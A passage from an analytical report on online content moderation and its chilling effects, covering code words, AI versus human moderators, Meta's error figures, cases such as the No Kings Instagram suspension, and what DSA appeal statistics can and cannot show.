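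The result depends on the platform removing toxic posts while leaving hostile reactions alone. Bao and Liu accept that removing some of those reactions too would make authors less averse to a bad reception, but they expect the basic mechanism to hold. Citron and Penney's case for moderation is largely about removing abuse aimed at individuals, so the two arguments concern somewhat different policies. In the model, being in the minority depends only on numbers, so a critic of an unpopular minister would gain from moderation. Clearer rules and better appeals would do nothing for an author who keeps quiet to avoid dislikes, because she is not afraid of the platform.

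### Code words

Many people who expect moderation still speak, but they use code words. In the summer of 2025, people posted videos of marches in Los Angeles against immigration raids and called the marches a "music festival" because they believed platforms were hiding news of the protests. BBC News' *The words you can't say on the internet* (2025) reports that the linguist Adam Aleksic found no evidence that platforms had done so. Viewers enjoyed understanding the code, so the coded videos became more popular than the plain ones, and their popularity convinced people that the censorship was real.

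Alex Pearlman, an American comedian with millions of followers, told the BBC that TikTok took down several of his videos about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein in one day and rejected his appeals, while Instagram and YouTube left the same videos up. He began to call Epstein "the Island Man", although he knew that much of his audience would not understand. The companies deny that they keep lists of banned words. But Meta openly limited the reach of political content between 2023 and 2025, so users in those years had reason to suspect that their political posts were being demoted.

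*You Can (Not) Say What You Want* (Steen, Yurechko and Klug, 2023) studied TikTok creators who change or invent words to get past moderation they consider unjust. *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation* (Zhao, 2026) measured how common this is in 200,913 Chinese videos that retell films, from 96 YouTube channels. Most of these channels also post on Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart. Zhao searched the captions for words where the creator had replaced Chinese characters with Latin letters, much as an English speaker might write "p0lice".

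In Zhao's study of film summary videos, about 80% of the channels disguised words, but only 15% of the videos contained an example. Among words that creators sometimes disguise, they altered 5.5% of those about killing, 3.2% of those about the police and 1.8% of those about the state. Film summaries contain little political argument, so the low rate for the state could mean that creators weren't worried about mentioning it or that they avoided the subject. Zhao didn't count emojis, nicknames or skipped words, so these rates are minimums.

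Creators seem to be guessing at what Douyin moderates. In a sample of captions, two commercial tools marketed as identifying risky words missed 64% of the words that creators had disguised, and flagged thousands of words that creators had left alone. A Douyin vice-president called some of the circulating word lists rumours and said the restrictions applied only to e-commerce. Zhao concludes that people's beliefs about moderation shape their language more than the actual rules do. That conclusion is plausible but not proved, because neither the tools nor the vice-president's remark shows what Douyin removes.

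The 498 videos with a paid advertisement are a small exception. Their creators had more to lose, so the deterrence account predicts that they would disguise more words. They disguised fewer overall, including words about drugs and the police, but more superlatives such as "first", which Chinese advertising law restricts and Douyin had explicitly warned sellers about. Clear rules may therefore make people cautious mainly about the words those rules cover, though 498 videos are too few to settle this.

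A softened view is harder to detect than a misspelling. One American in the survey by Wang and colleagues feared being called antisemitic, so they wrote milder posts about Palestine instead of calling for a ceasefire. This person feared other users, not a moderator, but fear of a moderator could soften a post in the same way.

### Rumours of suppression on TikTok

When investors led by Oracle's Larry Ellison took over TikTok's American business in early 2026, users quickly accused the app of suppressing political topics. Researchers who checked found no evidence of it, according to Michigan Public's *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* (2026). In Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?*, researchers explain that any censorship must have been too rare to affect overall trends. They add that their keywords may have missed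 some topics, and that TikTok releases too little data for a closer study of its recommendations. If huge numbers of users had gone quiet or switched to code words, those trends would probably have changed too.

Pew Research Center found that 86% of American TikTok users thought people felt free to express political views there, although only 7% posted any political content themselves. In Verasight's *Among TikTok users, many call its rules moderately strict* (2026), 13% of the 504 adults surveyed called the app's rules and norms very or extremely strict, which is about a fifth of those who use it. If moderation chilled speech only among the few users who post about politics, the results of both surveys would barely change.

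### Telling people that the judge is an AI

Experiments that tell people an AI moderates a platform usually measure trust. *Shall AI moderators be made visible?* (Ozanne, Bhandari and colleagues, 2022) reports a two-day trial on a simulated social network. Nearly 400 people took part, believing that they were testing a new platform, according to Newswise's *Users question AI's ability to moderate online harassment*. Participants saw a moderated comment that was either clearly harassing or ambiguous. Some were told that other users had moderated it, some that an AI had, and some were not told who had. The researchers measured how accountable and trustworthy the system seemed to participants, but not what they would write under it.

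In an experiment, researchers at Penn State found that people trust an AI moderator more when they think of machines' accuracy and objectivity, and less when they think of machines' inability to judge nuance. Barr reports in *Tackling misleading incivility online* that people generally trust human moderators more than AI.

However, people's trust in a moderator is a poor predictor of how freely they speak. Someone who thinks an AI is stupid may write freely because she expects to slip past it, or cautiously because she expects it to misread her. The Reddit data also suggest this, since people withdrew less after a bot's decision than after a human's, even though people in surveys trust humans more.

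*AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments* (2025) is more relevant because its participants had to write. They read a social media post, wrote a note saying whether it was misleading, and revised the note after receiving feedback they believed came from either a human expert or an AI. An AI wrote all the feedback, so this design can isolate the effect of labelling it as human or AI. But the feedback was only advice, nobody risked losing a post, and the notes assessed somebody else's claim instead of criticising a powerful actor.

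None of these experiments compared what people wrote when they expected a human to judge their political posts with what they wrote when they expected an AI to.

### An experiment on expectation alone

Such an experiment could recruit people who already have a complaint about a powerful actor, such as patients who are angry with the health ministry. A week beforehand, in a separate private survey, they would write what they think of the ministry and of several harmless subjects, including a bad film. These statements would show what each person might want to say. They would then spend a week on a trial network like the one Ozanne and colleagues used.

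The researchers would randomly assign participants to a human or an AI moderator, and to clear or vague rules. Both versions of the rules would summarise the same policy. The clear version would include examples showing that users may mock a minister or demand to "drag" her out of office but may not threaten her. The vague version would contain only an instruction to stay civil and avoid harmful content. In all four groups, participants who broke the rules would lose posting rights for the rest of the week. Every post would reach the same number of readers and draw similar replies, so that the audience effect in Bao and Liu's model could not affect the results.

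Two more groups would help explain any difference. One would be told that nobody checks the posts, and the other that an AI reads every post but cannot remove or penalise anything. The second group would test Penney's account against Schauer's.

The experiment could use real moderators, so that nobody has to lie to the participants. The moderators would announce their first decisions only after researchers had measured the outcome, say at the end of the second day, because once a post is removed, the experiment no longer tests the effect of expectation alone.

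The main outcome would be whether the criticism in each participant's private statement appears in public. A panel would first exclude any private statement that broke the rules. Separate raters, who do not know which group each participant is in, would then record whether the participant repeated the criticism, softened it, put it in code or dropped it. If complaints about the film shrank as much as complaints about the ministry, moderation would be making people cautious in general rather than specifically protecting the powerful.

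The experiment would have to be large. Suppose 60% of people voice their criticism when nobody checks what they say and 55% do when an AI checks. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, each of the six groups would need about 1,500 people, or about 9,000 in all. With 400 people in total, researchers could reliably detect only gaps of more than 20 percentage points.

Even then, participants would risk losing a few days on a network they had just joined, whereas a real user may risk losing an account she has built up over ten years, so finding no effect would not show that Facebook's users are unafraid. Meta could run a more realistic version by showing a random sample of its users different messages above the box where they write posts, some saying that an AI will check the post and others that a person will.

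## How often platforms remove speech by mistake, and whether critics are hit harder

People who expect moderation software to misjudge their political posts may be right. Much of the caution users describe is misplaced if Facebook wrongly removes one critical post in a thousand, but reasonable if it wrongly removes one in twenty. Meta's published error figure may not show which rate is closer to the truth, because it could be about the same in either case.

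Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) states that enforcement precision, the share of removals that were correct, averaged around 91% on Facebook and around 92% on Instagram worldwide at the end of the first half of 2026. Roughly one Facebook removal in eleven was therefore a mistake. Meta first published the figure for the third quarter of 2025, when it was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. The share of mistaken removals on Instagram may have fallen from nearly 13% to about 8% in less than a year, if Meta measured precision the same way both times.

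For that third quarter, Meta also reported its mistaken removals as a share of everything users posted. Users produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content, and Meta removed less than 1% of it in total and less than 0.1% by mistake. The 0.1% figure appears to come from applying an error rate of one in ten to the 1% removed. Meta didn't give the number of mistaken removals, but it could have been very large even though the average risk to any one post was tiny. If users produced 300 billion pieces of content, Meta could have removed up to 300 million of them by mistake in three months.

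### How Meta gets to 91%

The usual way to measure precision is to have reviewers check a random sample of removed posts against the rules, then report the share of removals they uphold. In its announcements, Meta defines the figure but does not describe the sample or the reviewers, or say whether the reviewers know the original decision. These details can affect the result. Meta's estimates of how much nudity, graphic violence and harassment people see rose in the third quarter of 2025, and the company attributed this largely to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work.

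In March 2026, Meta announced that AI tools would help with those estimates in future reports. It did not say the tools would help measure precision. But if a company used similar models to remove posts and to check the removals, the two models would tend to misread the same sentences, and the company's precision would look better than it was.

Meta judges mistakes against its own rules, so a removal under an unreasonably strict rule counts as correct. It reports separately on posts that break none of its rules but that it blocks in a particular country because of local law. It blocked posts for this reason more than 27 million times in the second half of 2025. Automated blocking in Indonesia drove the recent changes in that total, and much of it may have nothing to do with politics. But where insulting a minister is illegal, Meta could block a nurse's complaint and nobody would count it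 as a mistake.

Precision is a share of content removals, so it excludes demotions and, apparently, disabled accounts and rejected advertisements. Meta gives one global figure for each app, with no breakdown by language or country, although software that works well in English may do badly in Albanian. Even a breakdown by rule would not isolate political criticism, because no rule forbids it. A wrongly removed post attacking a minister would be counted under incitement, harassment or spam, along with wrongly removed song lyrics and personal arguments.

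An average over several months also hides short failures. In the fourth quarter of 2025, a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for what Meta called a very brief period. If mistakes double for one day in a 92-day quarter, the quarter's total rises by about 1%, too little to notice in a rounded percentage. Yet losing posts for even one day may seriously hurt a campaign if it happens on the eve of an election.

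Precision does not measure missed violations either, and a company can raise it by removing only the clearest cases. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports that after Meta halved its automatic removals, hateful comments aimed at American lawmakers rose from 6,900 to more than 30,000, and direct threats against President Trump rose from 800 to 1,900. American politics changed over the same period, so Meta's decision may not explain the whole increase, but one would expect fewer removals to have this effect. If Citron and Penney are right about abuse, some of the people who received those comments will have gone quiet, yet a higher precision figure would still count as progress.

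### The same 91% with unequal risks

An author's average risk follows from two of Meta's figures:

chance of wrongful removal = share of posts removed × (1 − precision)

With 1% of posts removed and 91% of those removals correct, the chance that a given post is removed by mistake is 0.09%. That is the average for all posts, and critics of the government could face a very different risk.

Suppose that users publish a million posts, of which 100,000 are political criticism, and the platform removes 10,000 posts, 900 of them wrongly. Criticism makes up a tenth of all posts and a tenth of the removed posts, but half of the wrongly removed ones, or 450 posts.

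| | Political criticism | Other posts | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 100,000 | 900,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Removed | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Removed wrongly | 450 | 450 | 900 |
| Precision | 55% | 95% | 91% |
| Chance of wrongful removal | 0.45% | 0.05% | 0.09% |

A critical post is nine times as likely as any other to disappear by mistake, and the platform can truthfully report a precision of 91% and an error rate below 0.1%. It removes criticism no more often than other speech, so a count of removals would not reveal the problem either. Someone who publishes 200 critical posts a year has a 59% chance of losing at least one wrongly, compared with 10% for someone who writes about football, if mistakes are independent. (The false-positive rate, strictly, is the share of rule-abiding posts that the platform wrongly acts on. Nearly all posts in this example follow the rules, so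 the numbers would barely change.)

These numbers are invented. With the same totals, critical posts could account for none of the 900 mistaken removals or all of them. If the mistakes were spread evenly, critical posts would account for 90. Meta could find out which case is closest to the truth by checking about 1,100 randomly chosen removals of political posts, enough to estimate the share that were correct to within three percentage points.

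### What European disclosures add

The DSA requires the largest platforms to report the accuracy of their automated tools separately for each official EU language. Meta therefore has to cover Maltese and Estonian, but not Arabic or Albanian, which many people in Europe use to argue about politics.

The Commission's public database of statements of reasons is even more detailed, and unlike Meta's precision figure, it covers demotions. But its entries do not include the post itself or record whether the decision was correct. Researchers can therefore count the posts a platform demoted for their supposed effect on elections, but not how many of those were harmless complaints about a mayor.

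The entries are also only as reliable as the companies' reporting. In *The DSA's Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023) analysed the 353 million statements that eight large social media platforms submitted in the first 100 days. A sizeable part of the data was inconsistent, and X had the most inconsistencies. Platforms also differed widely in what they restricted and how much they automated, but differences between Facebook and X, for example, may partly reflect how each company reports its decisions.

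### Unequal removals and unequal mistakes

Outside researchers have tried to measure political skew without the companies' records. For *Preventing "Torrents of Hate" or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (2024), The Future of Free Speech, a research centre at Vanderbilt University, collected comments from large Facebook pages and YouTube channels in Germany, France and Sweden, and had lawyers assess whether those that later disappeared were legal. Between 87.5% and 99.7% were legal, depending on the country and platform, with the highest share on German Facebook pages. More than half of the legal comments were ordinary expressions of opinion, without insults or hate speech.

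That is compatible with a precision of 91%, because platforms ban a great deal of lawful speech. Spam and most insults are legal, but deleting them can be correct under the rules. An outsider who sees a comment vanish also can't tell whether Facebook, the page's administrator or the comment's author deleted it, so comments that a newspaper deleted from under its own articles would count toward the total. The large share of ordinary opinions is still the most worrying result, since few platform rules forbid them, but it doesn't give Facebook's error rate.

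American conservatives have long complained that platforms single them out, and data on Twitter suspensions partly support them. *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (Mosleh, Yang and colleagues, Nature, 2024) followed 9,000 politically active Twitter users from October 2020. Half had shared a hashtag supporting Trump and half one supporting Biden. By summer 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

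The Trump group had also shared far more links to unreliable news sites. This difference remained when Mosleh and colleagues guarded against liberal bias among fact-checkers by using ratings from politically balanced groups of ordinary people, and from Republicans alone. They then simulated a policy that suspended people for sharing low-quality news, whatever their politics, and it also suspended conservatives more often. A neutral rule can therefore produce very unequal suspensions. The study does not prove that Twitter's rule was neutral, because the researchers had no record of why Twitter suspended each account.

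If critics of a government lose more posts than its supporters, they may have broken more rules, the platform may have made more mistakes about them, or both. Only the mistakes could give law-abiding critics good reason to be afraid.

The best evidence of unequal mistakes concerns Palestinians. In 2022 the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR) reviewed how Meta had handled posts about the violence in Israel and Gaza in May 2021. Meta commissioned the review on the Oversight Board's recommendation and gave BSR some of its internal data. Relative to the number of users, Meta had wrongly removed more content in Arabic than in Hebrew. BSR attributed part of the difference to Meta having a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew, and to Meta sending some Arabic posts to reviewers who did not know the dialect. BSR found no intentional bias, but concluded that Meta's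 moderation had affected Palestinians' freedom of expression.

Human Rights Watch (2023), in *Meta's Broken Promises*, examined 1,050 cases of removed or restricted content from October and November 2023 and judged that 1,049 involved peaceful support for Palestine. It had publicly asked people to send in cases, so the ratio mostly reflects who knew about the request and had something to report. The report is useful for its individual posts, which readers can judge for themselves, but it could not compare error rates as BSR did. BSR's comparison is five years old and concerns language rather than criticism as such, but it establishes that a company can make more mistakes about one side of a political conflict without anyone having decided to.

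Moderation can also change a political debate without making any mistakes. In *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2024) simulated removing toxic tweets from a representative set of 5 million American political tweets. They represented each tweet as an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and measured how far the removals shifted the whole collection. It shifted noticeably because some topics attract more anger, so a toxicity filter also removes part of the discussion of those topics. The loss of the rude words themselves did not cause the shift. The collection changed much less when a language model rewrote the toxic tweets politely instead.

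If people swear more about immigration raids than about tariffs, even a perfect filter for abuse will remove a larger share of the discussion about raids. Every removal would count as correct, so the platform's precision would not fall. Although this loss is not a chilling effect, it falls mostly on angry people, and critics of those in power are often angry.

### The No Kings account

On Saturday 17 October 2026, opponents of President Trump held thousands of "No Kings" events across the United States, mainly to encourage early voting in the midterm elections. Around 1.30 pm Eastern time, the movement's main Instagram account went offline. *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest* (Legum, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed.

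The account was gone for about 90 minutes, but the organisers could not post anything new on it until after 5 pm, so they lost its use for more than three and a half hours during the busiest part of the day. DeFrank (2026) reported that afternoon, in *No Kings Instagram Account Disappears Amid Nationwide Trump Protests*, that the coalition had demanded that Meta answer for the suspension and ensure that it never happened again to any account.

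Just after 6 pm, Meta's spokesman Andy Stone apologised and said that posting, sharing or commenting at a very high frequency can trigger automated systems, as had happened to No Kings in the lead-up to the protests. The organisers replied that "Meta's 'high-frequency' excuse doesn't add up". They said that in the previous 24 hours they had posted only a handful of times and livestreamed to thousands of people.

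Stone then gave a different explanation, saying that Meta's security systems had detected a tool based on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, reading profiles, posts and hashtags in intense bursts, at about four times the earlier volume. He said the rapid requests had resembled automated bot traffic, and he repeated the apology (Torff, 2026, *Meta Attributes Suspected Bot Activity for No Kings Instagram Suspension*).

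The first explanation was that the account published too much, and the second was that it read too much. The organisers' reply counts against only the first, because an account can post five times in a day while a volunteer's software collects thousands of posts through it. Stone may have begun with a careless summary of what his engineers told him, or Meta may not have known the cause when it first named one. An outsider cannot tell which without the system's logs.

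Legum also asked Meta whether the Trump administration or allied groups had contacted it about No Kings. The company did not answer and referred him to Stone's second statement.

On 20 October the Oversight Board (2026) criticised the suspension. Its co-chairs said Meta's systems for preventing mistakes should have caught the error. They also asked why No Kings accounts were not in cross-check, a programme in which a person reviews decisions about certain important accounts before they take effect. They warned that wrongly removing political speech before an election could create "an irreversible chill on political participation", but they cited no measurement of such a chill.

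If either of Meta's explanations is right, the software responded to the account's behaviour and not its opinions, so the case is weak evidence about how language models judge dissent. But a detector tuned to normal behaviour is most likely to misfire on the day of a national protest, when a movement has the most to lose. That would create a political skew even though the software did not assess political opinions.

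### Mistake, sabotage or intent

Legum lists other "errors" that affected Trump's critics. Meta at first rejected advertisements for *Musk*, a critical documentary about Trump's ally Elon Musk, and later called this a mistake. In September it disabled the accounts of Albanian groups protesting against a luxury resort planned by Trump's son-in-law, Jared Kushner, and again said it had made a mistake.

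Albanian protesters had already been losing accounts, and not always because a filter misclassified their posts. Repro Uncensored's *Coordinated Digital Attacks Target Activists Documenting Albania’s Flamingo Revolution* describes dozens of cases up to the end of August, most of which appeared to involve coordinated copyright complaints. Some accounts received several complaints within minutes. One person who had filed complaints admitted to being paid $1,800 in cryptocurrency to bring down several accounts. In such a case, a paying customer intended to silence the critics, and Meta's automated copyright system removed the accounts. Better language models would not help much if the platform acts on a complaint before anyone checks whether it is genuine.

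Brazil's presidential election produced the largest dispute. On 22 September, Revelando Brasil, an Instagram profile run by journalists, published a video about alleged links between the right-wing candidate, Flávio Bolsonaro, and a banker under investigation for fraud. Meta took the profile down the next day, less than two weeks before the first round, then restored it that afternoon and apologised, according to *On Eve of Brazil Elections, Meta Content Moderation Decisions Raise Questions* (Martins, 2026). The journalists said they received no warning and no explanation beyond a reference to community guidelines. By that Thursday the profile's two short videos had nearly 25 million views combined, so the takedown did little to suppress the story and may have drawn attention to it.

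On the same Wednesday, Meta briefly blocked President Lula da Silva's campaign from running advertisements. It told the campaign that some of its activities broke the rules, without naming the activities or the rules. The Oversight Board later said Meta had misapplied its anti-fraud policies, and thought expert reviewers should have handled the case.

Before the runoff, a survey by the non-profit CTRL+Z gathered more than 1,100 further reports of blocks, restrictions and sudden drops in reach, over 90% of them from Lula's supporters (Dias, *Meta Moderation Failures Loom Over Brazil's Runoff Presidential Election*, 2026). Some activists said Meta had classified their posts as terrorism or child abuse material. On 15 October a court ordered Meta to stop limiting the reach of Lula's accounts, and on 21 October federal prosecutors sued the company over bans and cuts in reach (Morales, *Brazil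 Prosecutors Sue Meta Over Bans*, 2026). Meta admitted to technical problems but denied political interference.

The 90% figure has the same weakness as Human Rights Watch's ratio. Dias co-founded and directs CTRL+Z, and once Lula's campaign had publicly accused Meta, his supporters had a reason to notice a drop in reach and a place to report it. Some of the drops may not have been real. Meta acknowledged a worldwide fault in how Instagram counted video views, and creators can't tell a counting error from a demotion by looking at their view counts. Lula was also the sitting president, so much of the restricted speech supported the government. Revelando Brasil is a better example of a platform wrongly removing criticism, in this case of a senator.

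*Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) describes how one decision can take down several accounts. Fran Soza Martínez, a Nicaraguan journalist in Berlin, lost the Instagram accounts of a podcast on queer and migrant life and of an equipment-hire service for artists after Meta closed the Facebook account linked to them. He says he never learned why, and Meta had never objected to his content before. If the closure was a mistake, a political podcast lost its Instagram account because of an error about a different account. Meta told Ströbele Romero that it gives the reasons the DSA requires.

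Critics who suspect that removals are deliberate can point to a motive in Meta's dealings with Trump. The company gave $1 million to his second inauguration and $5 million to a White House ballroom, and paid $25 million to settle his lawsuit over his suspension from Facebook. The suspicion that officials can have a page removed also has some basis. In October 2025 Pam Bondi, then the attorney general, said that the Justice Department had asked Meta to shut down a Facebook page about sightings of immigration officers in Chicago, and Meta did so.

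But a motive and a precedent don't show that anyone at Meta chose to suspend No Kings. A deliberate 90-minute suspension that made headlines and ended in two public apologies would be a poor way to please a president. Legum was collecting cases that involved Trump's critics, so his list couldn't show whether Trump's supporters suffered similar errors. It would be more useful to compare No Kings with other accounts whose activity suddenly quadrupled that weekend, including those of football clubs and Republican candidates. If Meta's system suspended them at the same rate, the politics of No Kings made no difference, but if it didn't suspend them, investigators would want to know who had set it up that way.

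### The insiders' complaints and Meta's 13%

Repro Uncensored recorded 210 takedowns of accounts on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026, about six times as many per month, according to bdnews24's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). More wrongful takedowns could explain the increase, but so could more people learning that Repro Uncensored collects reports, since its work on Albania and other disputes has made it better known. The totals also have no comparison group, so we cannot tell from them whether critics fared worse than other users.

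On 25 November 2026 the Guardian published interviews with Meta employees who said that replacing human moderators with AI had led to mistakes with political consequences. They said the AI systems struggled with nuance, especially in languages other than English, and removed legitimate posts. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes one employee who called the situation "really a mess" and had tried to contact colleagues about a problem, only to find that their teams no longer existed. Another said that even people who knew someone at Meta now found it hard to get help with a complicated case. Some staff also suggested that opaque AI systems could obscure contentious decisions.

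Second-hand reports disagree about the size of the cuts. Harrison Dupré writes that some teams had two-thirds or half of their former staff, whereas bdnews24 writes that layoffs had cut some teams by half or two-thirds. Using the two-thirds figure, a team of 30 would have 20 people left according to the first report and 10 according to the second.

The employees can see things that outsiders can't, and their complaint about language fits what BSR found in 2022. However, people who think the new systems work well had less reason to talk to a journalist, and those whose colleagues have lost their jobs to software may judge it harshly. An employee who sees many escalated cases sees the mistakes without the correct decisions, and so can't easily tell whether the error rate has gone up. In the published remarks, no employee links the AI systems to a particular political takedown.

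Meta replied that the same rules apply to everyone and that claims of enforcement based on political affiliation are baseless. It also cited the tests in which its AI made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations, a modest gain. Suppose human reviewers had made the 10,000 removals in the worked example, 900 of them wrongly. If "13% fewer mistakes" means that the share of removals made by mistake is 13% lower, the AI would cut that share from 9% to 7.8%. But it would also remove more posts because it finds more violations, so wrongful removals would fall only to about 850.

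Even on the more generous reading, in which the number of mistakes itself falls by 13%, to 783, critics could end up worse off. If the AI cuts mistakes on ordinary posts from 450 to 270, mistakes on political criticism can rise from 450 to 513. A critical post would then be 14% more likely to be wrongly removed than under human reviewers, and Meta's test and its employees' complaints would both be accurate.

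## What appeal statistics can and cannot show

When a platform removes a post by mistake, its author can appeal, and someone inside or outside the company then reviews the decision. The results are a poor check on Meta's claim that about 91% of its Facebook removals are correct, because people choose which decisions to appeal. Meta's figure can be right even though outside reviewers in Europe side against platforms more than half the time when they see the disputed content.

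### From 59% to 88%

Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin is one of the independent bodies that settle disputes under Article 21 of the DSA. It checks whether a platform followed its own rules. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026, when people and organisations sent the Centre more than 24,000 disputes. About 12,400 were eligible, meaning they fell within its remit and contained enough information. By the end of March, the Centre had overturned 1,714 decisions after reviewing the content and upheld 1,193. It made default decisions in another 7,378 cases, ruling for the user because the platform did not supply the disputed content.

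The overturn rate, or share of disputed decisions that the Centre reversed, depends on whether one counts the defaults:

Reviewed cases only: 1,714 ÷ 2,907 = 59%

With default decisions: 9,092 ÷ 10,285 = 88%

The Centre uses 59% as its headline figure. The 88% is a user's chance of receiving a favourable ruling, but it is the platform's error rate only if the platform was wrong every time it sent nothing. If the platform was right in all of those cases, the error rate would be 17%.

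The Centre overturned the platforms' decisions in more than three-quarters of the roughly 1,500 rulings in its first report, including default rulings. MLex's summary, *Most content-moderation decisions were overturned by EU appeals body, report finds* (2025), could lead a reader to think the Centre had overturned that share of all decisions made by four large platforms.

The results also differ a great deal by type of dispute. In this table, the number of account defaults is estimated by subtracting the other two types from the total.

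| What the user disputed | Decisions after review | Overturned after review | Default decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content left up | about 2,160 | 63% | about 1,100 |
| Content removed | about 590 | 52% | about 1,200 |
| Account suspended | fewer than 150 | 35% | about 5,000 |

If the default cases had gone the same way as reviewed cases of the same type, the platforms would have lost about 46% of all decided disputes. That is below the headline rate because most of the default cases concern accounts, where the Centre more often agreed with the platform. The estimate is rough, and it would be too low if platforms mainly sent the Centre the account cases they expected to win.

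About four in five of the decisions that the Centre overturned after review were decisions to leave up content such as racist comments about footballers, so most of the 59% has little to do with lost speech. Three organisations concerned with hate speech brought roughly a third of all the reviewed cases, and the Centre sided with them 68% of the time. For a nurse whose complaint about the health minister was removed, the relevant figure is the 52% for removed content.

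The Centre's figures include few cases under the rules most likely to be applied to her post. It overturned 22 of 36 removals (61%) under the rule on dangerous organisations and individuals, which can be applied to a journalist who names an armed group. Even if those 36 were a random sample, the true rate could be from about 45% to 75%. The Centre also overturned 12 of 20 removals for violence and crime, 35 of 77 for hate speech and 17 of 40 for harassment. The total for all four rules is 86 of 173, or about half. The Centre mentions "legitimate political speech" among the content that platforms removed unfairly, but it doesn't count political cases separately. The figures also exclude demotion, because the Centre only began to accept disputes about it in March 2026.

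Account disputes matter most to people who fear losing years of contacts, and these disputes have had the worst results. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram accounts. Platforms sometimes said they could not find the post behind a suspension, or sent the text of the user's profile instead. A default decision does not establish that the user was right.

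The Centre's newest figures, for October 2025 to September 2026, look worse for the platforms. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) gives 43,000 disputes and a 74% overturn rate across nearly 5,000 reviewed decisions, according to EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026). Part of the rise comes from fraud disputes, which the Centre began to take in December 2025. It found violations in 86% of more than 1,000 cases about suspected scams that platforms had left up. But without 1,000 such cases, the overturn rate would still be about 71%, so scams can't explain most of the rise. More disputes from campaign groups may account for some of the remainder, and so may worse moderation. The announcement doesn't give a separate rate for removed posts, so it's unclear whether authors like the nurse were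 more likely to win.

### How half of appeals can succeed when 91% of removals are right

Suppose a platform removes 100,000 posts, 9,000 of them wrongly. People who know they broke a rule have little reason to appeal, so suppose only 2% of them do, compared with 20% of those who broke no rule. Suppose also that appeal reviewers never make mistakes.

| | Removed wrongly | Removed rightly | All |
|---|---|---|---|
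| Removals | 9,000 | 91,000 | 100,000 |
| Appeals | 1,800 | 1,820 | 3,620 |
| Posts restored | 1,800 | 0 | 1,800 |

About half of the appeals succeed, although only 9% of the removals were wrong, so the overturn rate greatly overstates how often the platform errs. The number of restored posts greatly understates how many errors it makes, because the other 7,200 mistaken removals are never appealed.

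The gap depends on how much more often people appeal when they are in the right. In terms of odds, with perfect reviewers,

odds that an appeal succeeds = k × odds that a removal was wrong

where k is the appeal rate for wrongly removed posts divided by the appeal rate for rightly removed ones. In the example k is 10 and the odds of a mistake are 9 to 91, so the odds of success are about even. If 10% of the people who broke the rules appealed, k would fall to 2 and only 17% of appeals would succeed, with exactly the same 9,000 mistakes.

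The design of an appeals process can easily change the share of appeals that succeed. In a Reddit experiment described in *AppealMod* (2023), researchers required some banned users to provide more information before a moderator would look at their appeal. Many gave up, so moderators saw only about 30% of those appeals, yet they granted roughly as many as in a control group without the extra step. The success rate among the appeals they saw was therefore roughly three times the control group's, although the original bans were no less accurate.

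In that experiment, most people who gave up seem to have had weak cases, but obstacles can also deter people with good ones. Users in earlier research cited by *AppealMod* described appealing as "speaking into a void". *Rights without reach* (2025), by HateAid, a German organisation that supports targets of online abuse, reports incomplete feedback, missing reference numbers and, in some cases, no internal complaint procedure. Complaining too often can also be risky. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, counted 1.65 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints" in the second half of 2025, more than 1.5 million of them on YouTube. Most of those complaints may have been unfounded, but a user who has already lost several posts could reasonably worry about contesting another removal.

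It is unknown whether political critics appeal more or less often than other people. An organised campaign may contest every removal, while a civil servant who fears attention may not appeal. In the earlier example of unequal risks, moderation mistakenly removed 450 posts by critics and 450 by everyone else. If others appealed 20% of these removals, critics appealed only 5%, and every appeal succeeded, others would win 90 appeals and critics about 22. Critics would then account for half of the mistakes but only a fifth of the successful appeals, so their fear of appealing would make mistakes against them look rarer than they were.

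### What platforms report about their own appeals

Platforms decide most appeals themselves. Users appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' internal procedures in the DSA's first two years, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). For the second half of 2025, Maynard calculated a reversal rate of 39.1% from the 45.3 million complaints for which the largest platforms disclosed an outcome.

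Reversal rates differ so widely that they are unlikely to measure accuracy alone. YouTube reversed 9.6% of contested decisions, TikTok 46.2% and the online shop SHEIN 93.5%. YouTube may make fewer mistakes than TikTok, but it may also receive more unfounded complaints or be slower to admit its mistakes. The rates also depend on how well platforms review complaints. KPMG compared the audits that the DSA requires of platforms and found that internal complaint handling was among the duties that drew the most negative opinions from auditors.

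TikTok also reports that 97.6% of its automated enforcement decisions in the EU were accurate, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. Users' choice of which decisions to appeal does not fully explain the gap between that figure and a reversal rate of 46.2%. Software made about 94% of TikTok's 112 million removals, so an error rate of 2.4% would mean roughly 2.5 million mistakes. Yet TikTok reversed about 7 million decisions on appeal in what appears to be the same half-year. Appeals may cover account bans and other restrictions that the 112 million leaves out, or the staff who hear appeals may be more lenient than those who check accuracy. In either case, an author cannot use the 97.6% figure to judge how likely TikTok is to reverse a decision about her post.

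Even a small platform's appeal approval rate can depend on whether it counts duplicates. Automattic, which owns the blogging site Tumblr, approved 3,488 user appeals and rejected 3,935. It reports an approval rate of 42% because it includes another 865 duplicate appeals in the total. Without them, the rate is 47%.

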